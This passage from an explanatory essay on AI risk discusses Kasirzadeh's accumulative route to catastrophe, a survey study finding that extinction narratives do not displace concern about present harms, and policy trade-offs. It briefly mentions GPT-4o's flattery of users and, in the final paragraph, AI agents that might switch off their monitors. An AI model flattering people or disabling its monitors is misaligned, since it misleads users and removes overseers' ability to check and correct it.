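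Present harms could help cause a later catastrophe, as well as being evidence about one. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. On the familiar "decisive" route, an extremely capable system causes a sudden disaster. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken the institutions a society needs to cope with trouble, until a shock that the society would once have survived causes a collapse it can't reverse.

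This can happen only if the harms interact. Suppose fake voices and videos make people doubt real news, while automation costs many of them their jobs and AI-assisted attacks repeatedly disrupt banks and hospitals. A government might manage any one of these alone. If they all happen together, angry and distrustful citizens may ignore official advice during the next attack, which would make the attack more damaging and reduce trust in the government even further.

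Some of the eight cases could contribute to the fall of a civilisation. Listeners have become worse at recognising real voices as real, and the childcare benefit scandal gave many Dutch parents good reason to distrust the state. But there is no obvious way for Uber's pricing or GPT-4o's flattery to contribute, however bad they are for the people affected.

Kasirzadeh's idea is hard to test because societies also repair themselves while harms accumulate, as when Dutch judges and politicians eventually softened the repayment rules. To establish that a society is getting weaker, researchers would have to do more than list many harms. They would have to show that harms reinforce each other faster than institutions recover, and nobody has shown this for AI. But if Kasirzadeh is right, protecting people from today's harms would also directly reduce the risk of catastrophe, whatever those harms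 reveal about the companies.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics worry that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

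The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, so concern about one evidently doesn't have to reduce concern about the other. Participants were generally more concerned about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

However, a few headlines in a survey are a much weaker influence than years of news coverage. The experiments also measured what people say worries them, not how governments use budgets and legislators' time, which are more limited than worry. Brookings argues on these grounds that policymakers and researchers with scarce resources should spend most of their time on more urgent problems than extinction.

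Efforts to address present harms and extreme risks can also conflict when politicians negotiate a law. Mowshowitz describes a leaked bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would have set federal rules for advanced AI but overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. A legislator who cared only about catastrophe might accept that trade, while one who cared only about present harms might reject good rules for the most dangerous models. Some measures, such as giving independent auditors real access to a company, avoid this choice because the auditors could check both how its chatbot treats suicidal teenagers and whether its agents can switch off their monitors.
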